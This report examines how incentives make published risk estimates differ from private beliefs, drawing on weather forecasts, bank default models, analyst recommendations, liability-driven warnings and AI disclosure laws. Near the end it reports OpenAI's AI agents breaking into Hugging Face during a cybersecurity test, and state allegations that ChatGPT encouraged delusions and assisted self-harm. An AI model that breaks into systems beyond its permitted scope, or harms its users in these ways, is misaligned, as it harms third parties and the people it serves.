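| 80% | 76–84% | 48% |
| 90% | 84–96% | 68% |

The ranges in the middle column are the limits of Bickel and Kim's calibration test, which all these forecasts passed except the 20% ones. The formula's predictions are far off. For 60% forecasts, it predicts rain about a quarter of the time, but it rained on more than half of those days.

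The later data support the same conclusion. When the forecast one day ahead was 20%, it rained about 11% of the time, which implies a ratio of 2. That ratio correctly predicts rain about 5% of the time after a forecast of 10%, but its predictions for higher forecasts are too low. It predicts 18% after a forecast of 30%, when the true figure was 26–31%, and 43% after a forecast of 60%, when the true figure was 58–73%.

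The test assumes that the forecasters' private judgements were calibrated, which nobody measured. When they forecast a 60% chance of rain, they could have privately underestimated the chance by exactly enough to cancel their shading, but that would be a remarkable coincidence.

Silver's figures for local television fit a constant ratio better. It rained on 10% of the days with a 20% forecast, which implies a ratio of 2.25. At that ratio, it would rain 64% of the time after an 80% forecast, and the reported figure is 70%. Two rounded numbers are a weak test, but a constant ratio remains possible for local stations, although it does not fit the Weather Channel's forecasts.

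A different kind of asymmetric loss could still explain the channel's record. Perhaps viewers resent surprise rain only when the forecast sounded dry. If they wouldn't blame the forecaster for a shower after a 60% forecast, the forecaster gains nothing by raising 60% to 80%. Gizmodo gives roughly this explanation, saying that people ignore a 10% chance, so the channel raises it to 20%. The explanation is reasonable, but it was fitted to the data afterwards, so the same data can't also confirm it.

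### Software, policy and motive

Bickel and Kim had a more mundane explanation. They concluded that the bias in the low forecasts came in when people adjusted them. The channel's computers produced a first forecast, and its meteorologists then adjusted the nearer days but rarely changed forecasts more than six days ahead. The adjusted forecasts were much more accurate overall, despite this bias. Bickel and colleagues repeated the conclusion in an earlier conference version of the 2011 study. The regional tables are consistent with it, since forecasts of 20% were roughly right in most regions eight days ahead, when the forecasts came from the computers alone.

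The meteorologists changed a description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than typing in probabilities. Software then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would match the new description. It counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast, so it apparently treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same. That may also be why the channel published 10% only half as often as 20% in its same-day forecasts.

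If so, a meteorologist could believe the chance of rain was 5% while the website displayed 20%, even though nobody had decided to exaggerate.

The software can't be the whole explanation. Indifference between 5% and 20% would make the numbers imprecise, but it doesn't explain why they were too high rather than too low. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, offered a motive. *tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012) quotes Silver's New York Times Magazine article, in which Rose said that with zero bias towards rain "we'd probably be in trouble".

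Rose was also the meteorologist and software designer who had explained the forecasting process to Bickel and Kim, so the technical and commercial explanations both rely partly on the same source. They are compatible, since a company that expected complaints about surprise rain had little reason to fix software that erred towards rain. But Rose's remark shows only that the channel saw an advantage in the bias, not that any meteorologist believed one number and chose to publish another. The seasonal pattern doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because summer brings both isolated thunderstorms and more outdoor plans that rain can spoil.

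The evidence of intent is much stronger for the channel's avoidance of 50% forecasts. According to Silver, the channel for many years rounded 50% up to 60% or down to 40%, because an even chance might seem wishy-washy. Bickel and colleagues also call the practice intentional, and say the channel believed users would take 50% to mean that the forecaster didn't know. They point out that 50% is a strong statement, since it rained only about 22% of the time. The record and the company's explanation agree, and both point to deliberate shading. But the rounding moved a forecast by only ten percentage points, in either direction.

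The cause of the wet bias at low probabilities is less clear. Most likely, it began with the software or the meteorologists' habits, and the channel tolerated it because viewers did. Tolerating an error for commercial reasons is less serious than telling the public the chance of rain is 20% while believing it is 5%.

Even this much depended on inside knowledge. The meteorologists had hardly changed the 60% forecasts made eight or nine days ahead, but an outsider with only the record might have been most suspicious of those. In all seven regions they overstated the chance of summer rain by more than 20 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for day-ahead forecasts of 20%.

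### The same problem in public works

Cost estimates for public works raise the same problem. Flyvbjerg distinguishes bad luck, optimism and deliberate misstatement as causes of overruns. Bad luck is the easiest to doubt, because on its own it should make projects cost less than estimated about as often as it makes them cost more. A larger sample of projects would measure the overruns more precisely, but it would not help to separate optimism from deliberate misstatement.

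Honest errors can produce a one-sided record if decision makers pick the projects that look cheap. Suppose every project on a list will really cost $100 million, and honest engineers are equally likely to estimate $80 million, $100 million or $120 million. If the government builds only those with estimates of $100 million or less, the average estimate for the projects it builds is $90 million, and their total cost exceeds the estimates by about 11%, even though the engineers had no bias toward low estimates. Rain forecasts don't have this problem because the weather happens whatever the forecast was.

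Another advantage of rain forecasts is that forecasters get feedback every day. A meteorologist who is wrong in the same direction for a year has had hundreds of chances to notice, so the bias is harder to excuse as an honest mistake than it would be for an engineer, who may see only a few large projects finished in a career.

But feedback only helps forecasters who check their forecasts against the weather. Brooks and colleagues suggested that the Oklahoma City media may never have done so, that they may have thought the public wanted something other than accuracy, or that they may have believed their forecasts were valuable even when the quality was poor. The first explanation describes honest error, while the second would give the media a reason to shade their forecasts. Brooks and colleagues could not tell from fourteen months of data which explanation was right.

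### Events that leave no record

Estimates of the risk of a one-off catastrophe can't be checked against a track record. Bickel and Kim had 4,930 tests of a single forecast probability. A company that publishes an annual risk of disaster gets one test a year, and if the risk is small, the result is nearly always that no disaster happens.

Suppose a company publishes an annual risk of 1%, and an outsider thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Ten years pass without a disaster. The chance of this was about 90% if the risk was 1%, and about 60% if it was 5%, so the outsider should now be about 60% confident in the lower figure. The outsider would need about 111 years without a disaster to become 99% confident. With rain forecasts, suppose an outsider thinks "20%" is equally likely to mean 20% or 5.5%. If the true figure is 5.5%, the outsider could typically become 99% confident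 of that after about 50 forecasts.

The company's product will also have changed long before then. Checking calibration means treating many forecasts as repeated attempts at the same task, but the risk from one generation of a technology may be a poor guide to the risk from the next. A disaster in the first year wouldn't prove that the company had been dishonest, since events with a 1% chance sometimes happen.

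The usual substitute is to score the same people on forecasts that can be checked, such as AI company leaders' forecasts of technical progress. The Weather Channel's record is a reason for caution. Someone who checked only its same-day forecasts of 60% from 2004–06 would have found them well calibrated and had no reason to doubt its 20% forecasts, which were poorly calibrated.

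## Evidence from comparing forecasters with different incentives

The Weather Channel and the National Weather Service often disagreed about the chance of rain, but commercial pressure is only one possible reason, since they also had different staff, software and procedures. A better test would hold the task fixed and change only what the forecaster gains from the answer. If the published number then shifts in the direction that benefits the forecaster, the incentive is probably the cause. Researchers don't need to know the outcome to run this test, so it could work even for events that happen too rarely for them to measure the forecasts' accuracy.

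Finance comes closest to providing such a test, because several firms often estimate the same risk at the same time under different rules.

### Banks that estimate their own risks

Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Banks usually want to hold less capital than regulators want them to. Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in Germany in 2007, let large banks use their own models to estimate each business borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

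The supervisor approved these models gradually over several years. In the meantime, banks reported estimates for all their business loans, but only the estimates from approved models affected how much capital they needed. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this delay to compare the two groups of estimates. Their data cover 45 banks from 2008 to 2012, with 237,985 yearly loan records where the estimate affected capital and 59,000 where it did not.

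| Loans | Average reported chance of default | Share that defaulted within a year | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate affected capital | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Estimate did not affect capital | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

The same banks produced the estimates in both rows. Their estimates were about a third too low where a low estimate let them hold less capital, and somewhat too high where it didn't. The estimates that affected capital were too low in all five years, which included a recession and a recovery, so an unexpected downturn is not a good explanation for the error.

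These averages could still mislead if the two groups contained different kinds of borrower. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that had borrowed from at least two of the banks, one whose estimate affected its capital requirement and one whose estimate did not. Both banks were estimating the same thing, because a firm that defaults on one loan normally counts as defaulting on all of them. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29% lower. Correcting an error of that size for a typical borrower would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%. Banks with less capital to spare, which had more to gain from low estimates, also reported lower risks for the same firm than banks with more.

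The study's most dramatic figures come from the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, where banks reported an average risk of 0.06% but 0.53% of the loans defaulted, nearly nine times as many. Sorting loans by their reported estimates exaggerates this gap, because even honest estimates are sometimes too low by chance, and those estimates collect in the lowest group. Chance can't explain the whole pattern, since it would also make the highest estimates too high, and they too were too low. But when Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same firm, which is less vulnerable to the sorting problem, the underreporting was only about 7% larger for relatively safe borrowers than for relatively risky ones.

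They also calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the banks' required capital for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Some of this gap may be due to honest error, since €24.4 billion of it comes from the group with the lowest estimates.

### Price as a measure of private judgement

If two banks with different incentives publish different risk estimates, this suggests that the incentives affected the estimates, but each bank may have believed its own number. The interest rate a bank charges is evidence of what it believes, because a bank that underestimates risk when it sets the rate will lose money.

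Suppose a bank borrows at 3%, lends €100 for a year, and expects to recover €55 if the borrower defaults. To break even, it must charge about 3.5% if the borrower has a 1% chance of default, and about 4% if the chance is 2%. A bank that believes the chance is 2% can reduce the capital it must hold by reporting 1% to its supervisor. But if it also uses 1% to set the interest rate, it should expect to lose about 50 cents on every €100 it lends. It therefore has an incentive to report 1% while still using 2% to set the rate.

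In the German data, banks charged higher interest rates on the loans that they reported to the supervisor as safer, even when the loans were to the same firm in the same period. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew about the risk. The supervisor did not see the interest rates, so it could not have made this comparison.

Interest rates are a noisy measure of belief, though. The researchers had to infer them from firms' total interest payments, which they could do for only 11,759 yearly records. Rates also depend on other things, such as how easily the borrower could borrow elsewhere, and the averages in the table suggest that these mattered a lot. The loans whose estimates affected capital defaulted about 0.4 percentage points more often. Even if banks recovered nothing from defaulters, that would justify an interest rate difference of only about 0.45 points, roughly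 half the actual difference. So the rates are decent evidence that banks didn't think these loans were safer, but nobody could use them to calculate the exact probability a bank had in mind.

The interest rates are also evidence against one of the more plausible innocent explanations, that firms may tend to borrow from whichever bank's model is most optimistic about them, much as governments may tend to build the projects with the lowest cost estimates. The lending bank's risk estimate would then be too low even if it was honest. But an optimistic bank should win customers by charging less, and these banks charged more.

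Two loans to the same firm can have different terms, which might explain different interest rates. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, largely avoided this problem by studying syndicates, in which several banks share one loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risks to their regulators than other members of the same syndicate. The result held after allowing for fixed differences between banks, such as some always being more optimistic. Low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the loan's price, which suggests that they left out information the lenders had used to set it.

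The underestimates could have arisen without anyone falsifying a number, and Behn and colleagues say they are not accusing the banks of outright fraud. Banks' estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when those loans moved to the new system. The problem was mostly in new loans. Estimates fell short of actual default rates by more for loans made in the 12 months after the reform than for loans made in the 12 months before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. One possibility is that banks stopped feeding unfavorable "soft" information into their models, such as doubts about a firm's managers. In that case, nobody would have altered the models' output, but it would have been based on incomplete information. If the people who set the interest rate knew about those doubts, what the bank reported still differed from what they believed.

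Banks report a level of loss that their trading should typically exceed on only one day in a hundred. A well-calibrated bank would therefore exceed it two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported level substantially more often in the following quarter. The effect was especially strong when the financial system was under stress and among banks with larger trading operations.

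The underestimates could be honest mistakes, because capital tends to fall when markets are turbulent, and a model built on calmer times will then underestimate losses. Begley and colleagues respond to this objection by using a feature of the Basel rules that makes the benefit of underreporting jump at certain points. Turbulence is unlikely to jump at the same points, so this strengthens the case that the incentive caused the underreporting. However, unlike the interest rates on German loans, the excess losses are not evidence of what anyone at the bank believed.

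### Analysts with two audiences

Stock analysts tell investors whether to buy, hold or sell a company's shares, and forecast its earnings. They very rarely recommend selling. This may be because they are honestly optimistic about the companies they choose to follow, or because they want to please those companies and encourage people to trade.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing how small and large investors respond to analysts' recommendations and earnings forecasts. In American data from 1994 to 2002, small investors followed recommendations fairly literally, while large investors discounted them and paid more attention to whether an analyst had raised or lowered an earnings forecast. An analyst can therefore attract small investors with an inflated recommendation without misleading large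 ones. Inflating the earnings forecast has less appeal, partly because managers often prefer a low forecast shortly before they announce results, so that they can beat it.

An analyst who is honestly optimistic about a company should give it both a high recommendation and a high forecast, while one who says whatever is useful to say to each audience might combine a high recommendation with a low forecast. Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared ordinary analysts with "affiliated" ones, whose banks had recently helped the company sell shares and who therefore had more reason to please its managers.

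Among affiliated analysts, those with the most positive recommendations relative to the consensus made the most negative earnings forecasts. A one-standard-deviation increase in the optimism of their recommendations went with forecasts over 50% more pessimistic relative to the consensus. Unaffiliated analysts showed no such pattern. The difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the evidence is only suggestive. But the difference also appeared among analysts who were affiliated with some companies and not others, which makes it hard to attribute to personality.

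However, recommendations and earnings forecasts estimate different things, so an analyst could sincerely expect disappointing earnings this year and still think the shares are cheap. Some recommendations were also out of date, because only about a quarter of forecasts came with a new recommendation on the same day. Affiliated analysts waited 68 days longer than others before downgrading a company, but only eight days longer before upgrading one. The delay in downgrading looks self-serving, though it could also come from reluctance to accept bad news.

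It is hard to say how common the behavior is. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's simpler measure classifies 76% of comparisons between a recommendation and a forecast as strategically distorted. A more refined measure, which infers a recommendation from the analyst's own forecasts, classifies 52% as distorted. Under that measure, 29% of comparisons differed in the opposite direction, so some of the 52% may be noise. The behavior was persistent, though. After a distorted comparison, the same analyst's next comparison for a different stock was distorted 70% of the time, compared with 32% after an undistorted one.

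Xing and Li (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who combined relatively high recommendations with relatively low forecasts were less accurate, but more likely to stay at their firm or avoid demotion.

Analysts' private conversations would provide a closer comparison, because an analyst can give opposite advice about the same stock in public and in private. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) cites earlier research in which analysts gave the public overly optimistic recommendations while providing useful information to a small circle of fund managers. That doesn't by itself show that the two messages conflict, since an analyst could privately give fund managers more detail in support of the same advice.

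### Ratings and the agency's own model

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies rated thousands of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds whose income is divided into layers and sold to investors. The top layer is paid first and usually gets the highest rating, AAA. The bank that assembles a CDO pays for the rating and wants the AAA layer to be as large as possible, because investors pay more for it.

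In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the size of the AAA layer in 916 CDOs with the size a leading rating agency's own model supported. The agency frequently allowed a larger layer than the model did, and it tended to make the biggest adjustments where the model supported the smallest layers. Before April 2007, about nine in ten AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, the next rating down.

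The CDOs with large adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades than the others. If the agency's staff had made the adjustments because they knew something that the model left out, these CDOs should have performed about as well as the rest. The adjustments were therefore probably bad judgement, dishonest judgement or both. The model's output doesn't show which, since the staff may have sincerely distrusted it.

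### Economic forecasters, named and anonymous

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias In Macroeconomic Forecasts*, model a forecasting contest in which all the forecasters believe the same thing. Suppose 100 forecasters each think growth has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 3%. If those who turn out to be right share the publicity, 60 will publish 2%, 20 will publish 1% and 20 will publish 3%. Each forecaster then expects the same share of the publicity, so nobody gains by switching. The forecasters appear to disagree although their beliefs are identical, and 40 of them have published a number they consider unlikely.

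Laster and colleagues tested the idea on twenty years of forecasts of US economic output from the Blue Chip Economic Indicators survey. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it widely. Forecasters in the industries where pay was most likely to depend on publicity departed furthest.

The accuracy of the consensus doesn't show that the others were shading their forecasts, because averaging cancels out honest errors as well. The differences between industries are better evidence, but firms that want publicity may hire people with unusual opinions. The study has no separate measure of what the forecasters believed.

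Lamont found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that forecasters made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. Lamont attributes this to concern for reputation, but forecasters might also become more stubborn with age or keep using methods that no longer work, in which case their private judgements would have become worse too.

Anonymity could help distinguish these explanations. Lamont's data came from a Business Week survey, which published forecasters' names. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeats the test with a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey that releases individual forecasts without names, and its results contradict Lamont's. The paper traces the conflict to a difference in how the two surveys work, and anonymity is the most natural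 candidate. If forecasters' honest predictions got worse with age, their anonymous forecasts should have got worse too.

This is weak evidence that anonymity changes what people publish, since the two surveys covered different groups of forecasters and Lamont's finding may just be fragile. Anonymity also doesn't guarantee candor, because a busy economist may send the anonymous survey the same number already given to clients. A better test would collect named and anonymous forecasts of the same figure from the same people on the same day, and pay for accuracy only on the anonymous ones.

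### Choosing a second measure of belief

Even that test would work only if the anonymous forecast were close to what people believe. Varying the incentive can show that incentives affect the published number, but finding a gap between that number and internal beliefs requires a second measure of belief, such as the interest rate a bank charges, an agency's model or the advice an analyst gives to another audience.

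The second measure may also have problems. Affiliated analysts have reasons to raise their recommendations and to lower their earnings forecasts, so the gap between the two overstates how far either one is from the analysts' private judgement. A model's output may be about exactly the right event and still not represent anyone's opinion.

Price has the advantage of being expensive to fake. Suppose the bank in the earlier example learned that its supervisor would start checking interest rates, so it charged the rate for a 1% risk to match its report. Under the standard Basel formula, reporting 1% instead of 2% reduces the capital requirement on a €100 loan by about €1.80. If capital costs ten percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the bank saves about 18 cents but gives up about 50 cents in interest, so it would have been better off reporting the risk honestly.

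## Evidence from warnings written under legal liability

A company that fears lawsuits often gains from mentioning every danger it can think of, whereas a bank may gain from making a loan look safe. In the simple liability model described earlier, a company's cheapest option is to warn about nearly everything in words and give no numbers. American drug labels and company filings provide two tests of this prediction.

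### Drug labels

Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload* describes a 2011 study of the side effects listed on American drug labels. Jon Duke, Jeff Friedlin and Patrick Ryan used software to extract the side effects from 5,602 labels that were on a federal website on one day in December 2009. The median label listed 49 side effects, but some extremely long labels raised the mean to about 70. About one in ten listed more than 150, and the longest listed 525.

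The Food and Drug Administration had issued guidance in 2006 to discourage such lists. Duke and colleagues concluded that the guidance did not seem to have reduced "overwarning", although data from a single day are a limited test of that.

Duke told Live Science that much of the labeling had less to do with toxicity than with protecting manufacturers from lawsuits (*Average Drug Label Lists Whopping 70 Side Effects*). That is plausible, but the number of side effects listed doesn't prove it. *CYA TMI*, a blog post at Better Health, reports that the 200 most commonly dispensed drugs had a median of 79 listed side effects, compared with 47 for other drugs. A popular drug exposes its maker to more lawsuits, but it also generates more reports of side effects, which is how the researchers explained the difference.

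A long list of warnings doesn't necessarily show a gap between what a company publishes and what it believes, since every warning may be true. A company may also leave out numbers because it doesn't have them. When patients report a side effect after a drug goes on sale, the manufacturer often doesn't know how many people took the drug, so it can't calculate a rate. To find out how liability affects warnings, researchers need to compare companies that face different risks of being sued.

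### Risk factors in company filings

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave American companies a legal reason to publish warnings to investors. It protects a company from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong if the forecasts came with "meaningful cautionary statements", a protection lawyers call a *safe harbor*. In 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made most public companies list their main risk factors in their annual reports, whether or not they wanted the protection.

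In *Carrot or Stick*, Nelson and Pritchard (2014) estimated how likely companies were to face a securities fraud suit, then randomly sampled 181 that had ranked in the riskiest tenth at least once and 112 that had never ranked in the riskiest four tenths. The median length of the high-risk companies' warnings grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. The low-risk median never exceeded 600 words while disclosure was voluntary. It rose sharply once the SEC required disclosure, but was typically still less than half the high-risk median.

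Fear of lawsuits made the warnings longer. While disclosure was voluntary, companies at high risk of being sued also revised their warnings more each year and wrote them in more readable language. Their warnings were informative, since high-risk companies with unusually long lists tended to have more volatile share prices over the following year. This wasn't true of low-risk companies. After 2005, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

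Liability can lead companies to disclose real information, at least when they would otherwise say little. But investors can use the length of a list of warnings only to judge that a company is risky overall, not to judge which of forty hazards is likely.

Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate*, examined judges' rulings and found that longer and more generic warnings did better in court. In principle, though, courts could push companies to be more specific. The law firm Katten, in *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, calls it well settled that warnings applicable to any company give too little protection.

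The 2018 working version of *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate* examines whether judges in 144 lawsuits accepted the company's warnings as adequate. The probability of rejection was 7.6% lower for warnings at the 75th percentile of length than for those at the 25th. One judge noted approvingly that Motorola's risk factors ran to more than eight pages. The probability was 13.7% lower at the 75th percentile of vagueness than at the 25th, with vagueness measured by how rarely the warnings mentioned specific names, places, dates or amounts.

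The vagueness result came mostly from missing names rather than missing numbers, so the study doesn't show that judges penalize companies for publishing probabilities. It may not show cause and effect at all, because the longer warnings could have been better in ways the study didn't measure.

The SEC's staff also tended to ask companies to disclose more. In a random sample of 200 letters they sent companies about risk factors, they asked for an additional risk in 57 and for the removal of one in only seven. Companies seem to learn from this treatment. Cazier and colleagues found that when a judge accepted a company's wording, other companies in its industry borrowed it more often, and that rulings on risk factors prompted those companies to lengthen their own lists.

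Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chair, was a commissioner when the agency adopted the 2005 rule on risk factors. In a February 2026 speech, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival and Disclosure*, he recalled expecting two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The risk factor section is now one of the longest in the average annual report. In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary from any company whose risk factors exceeded 15 pages, and many companies added one without shortening the section.

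Investors still learn something from these lists. Studies reviewed in the 2018 version found that share prices react more strongly to specific warnings than to generic ones, and that risk factors can help predict trouble at particular companies. But another study reviewed there found that the market's reaction to unexpected risk factors had weakened over time.

### When the law treats a gap as deception

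The leading American case on insincere opinions concerns Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes. When Omnicare sold shares in 2005, it told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued too.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that an opinion isn't a false statement merely because it proves wrong. But a company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion it states, or if it omits facts about the opinion's basis and the omission makes the statement misleading to a reasonable investor. For example, a company might sincerely say it believes its conduct is lawful without ever having asked a lawyer. Investors would assume that it had checked, so the statement could mislead them even though it matches what the company believes.

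This second route is easier to prove than an insincere opinion, because it depends on what the company did and knew, and there may be records of both. Even proof of insincerity isn't always enough. The Court gave the example of a chief executive who claims that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market but doesn't believe it. If she turns out to be right, she isn't liable under the share-offering law the Court was interpreting. She is like the imaginary forecaster who shades an estimate upward and accidentally gets a perfect record.

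A warning can also mislead when the event has already happened. A company that warns "our data could leak" when it knows the data has leaked is describing a certain event as only possible.

In 2018, Google discovered that a software fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly filings that its risk factors had not materially changed. Investors sued. According to their complaint, an internal memo had warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and executives chose to keep quiet. In 2021, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed the main claims to proceed. It reasoned that describing risks only as future possibilities can mislead investors if some of those risks have already come true. Alphabet later settled for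 $350 million.

The same court went further in a 2023 ruling on Facebook. The company had warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business, even though it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook argued that the harm to its business hadn't yet happened. The court ruled that the warning could still be misleading because the misuse had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it.

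In both cases the judges had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, so neither ruling is a finding that anyone lied. Not all courts agree with this approach. In an unpublished 2015 decision involving the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that warnings about the future generally aren't statements about the present, so investors can't sue over them on this ground.

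Companies can adapt to the Ninth Circuit's approach by writing that leaks "have occurred and may occur again". This is more honest than writing that leaks "could" occur, but readers still can't tell whether there was one leak or a hundred.

### Whose belief the court looks at

Anyone suing a company over an insincere statement has to attribute a state of mind to the company, and courts do this in several ways. In *Southland* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked at the state of mind of the officials who made or approved the statement or supplied information for it. Under that approach, a safety engineer's alarm doesn't make the company's reassurance fraudulent if the engineer never told any of those officials.

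The First Circuit allowed a much broader approach in a 1987 criminal case about a bank's failure to report large cash withdrawals, letting the jury treat the bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. Under this approach, a company could "know" of a danger that no single employee had recognized, because each held only one piece of the evidence. That would not be a gap by this report's definition, since nobody's private judgement differed from the published estimate.

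Investors can sometimes sue a company over a false statement without first naming the person who knew it was false. In a 2008 case against the telecommunications company Tellabs, the Seventh Circuit gave the hypothetical example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. Someone senior enough to approve the announcement would have known it was false. This reasoning is harder to apply to catastrophic risk estimates, which are rarely so clearly wrong.

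Under *Omnicare*, a company can also call a practice lawful without mentioning one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior lawyers approved the practice. The ruling doesn't give a formula for closer splits, so if 40% of a company's safety researchers thought a published risk estimate was far too low, a court would have to decide whether readers would have expected the company to say so.

### Rules for AI developers

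California's SB 53, a law in force since 1 January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident, such as a biological weapon attack.

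SB 53's ban exempts a statement made in good faith only if it was also reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely believed a careless estimate would not be exempt. The law doesn't specify whose good faith counts. The ban covers overstating risk as well as understating it, so a developer that exaggerated the danger to influence regulators could in principle break the law.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. The law's protection for whistleblowers may matter more, because it covers employees responsible for managing serious safety risks, who are among the people most likely to know of a gap. A developer can't punish these employees for telling the attorney general or a manager about what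 they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law.

New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules cover similar ground.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Duties concerning risk statements | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for good faith | $1 million per violation |
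| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports, on a model close to SB 53 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 | Risk assessment, and no misleading answers to regulators' formal requests | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

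The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to send regulators a report on each of their most capable models and its risks. They can describe a risk in words instead of giving a probability.

Neither California nor the EU has settled how developers should measure the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that California's SB 53 also leaves the method largely open. This makes a published estimate hard to challenge. If two respectable methods give 0.1% and 5%, a developer that publishes the lower figure can defend it as reasonable, whatever its staff believe.

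SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't compare them with what a developer publishes, but officials can.

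SB 53's ban on misleading statements is less than a year old, and courts have had little chance to decide what "reasonable under the circumstances" means for a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

### The state suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over the safety of its products, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

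California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a different event, as the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. Before the suit, OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot".

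The October suits come closer to alleging a gap, because they contrast what OpenAI told the public with how its product behaved. But the states might win without showing that anyone at OpenAI privately thought ChatGPT was unsafe. Claims that a company oversold its product's safety usually rest on state consumer-protection laws, which often don't require proof of intent. California's allegation is mainly about conduct, and a company can fail to prevent an accident it foresaw without ever having published an estimate of the risk.

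### The case for safe harbors

A company that writes down a high estimate gives future plaintiffs evidence that it foresaw the harm. The argument for a safe harbor is that companies would publish more honest estimates if doing so exposed them to less liability.

The earlier liability model gives a rough idea of how a safe harbor would affect what companies publish. In that model, K is the weight of a published estimate as evidence against the company. When K was $100 million, the company in the example published only its estimates below 1%. A safe harbor that cut K by 99%, to $1 million, would raise that limit only tenfold, to 10%, so the company would still withhold its most alarming estimates.

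A safe harbor could also reduce shading, depending on how K compares with M, the model's penalty for understating the risk. If K is larger, every reduction in the published number saves the company money, so it will publish the lowest number it can. If M is larger, publishing the honest number costs the least. A legislature can therefore encourage honesty by lowering K or raising M, but a safe harbor that lowers both may achieve nothing.

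There is some evidence that legal protection makes companies say more. A summary of research by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) compares companies that already listed their risks before 2005 with those that started when the SEC required it. The second group then issued more forward-looking statements, apparently because managers thought the new warnings made lawsuits less likely. But many such statements are profit forecasts, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more candid about danger.

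The 1995 safe harbor also has a serious flaw as a model for risk estimates. If a company's warnings are adequate, courts typically dismiss claims about its forecasts without asking whether it believed them. This can protect a company that publishes one number and believes another, as long as its list of warnings is good enough. (The statute excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus has to rely on a similar protection that courts developed earlier.)

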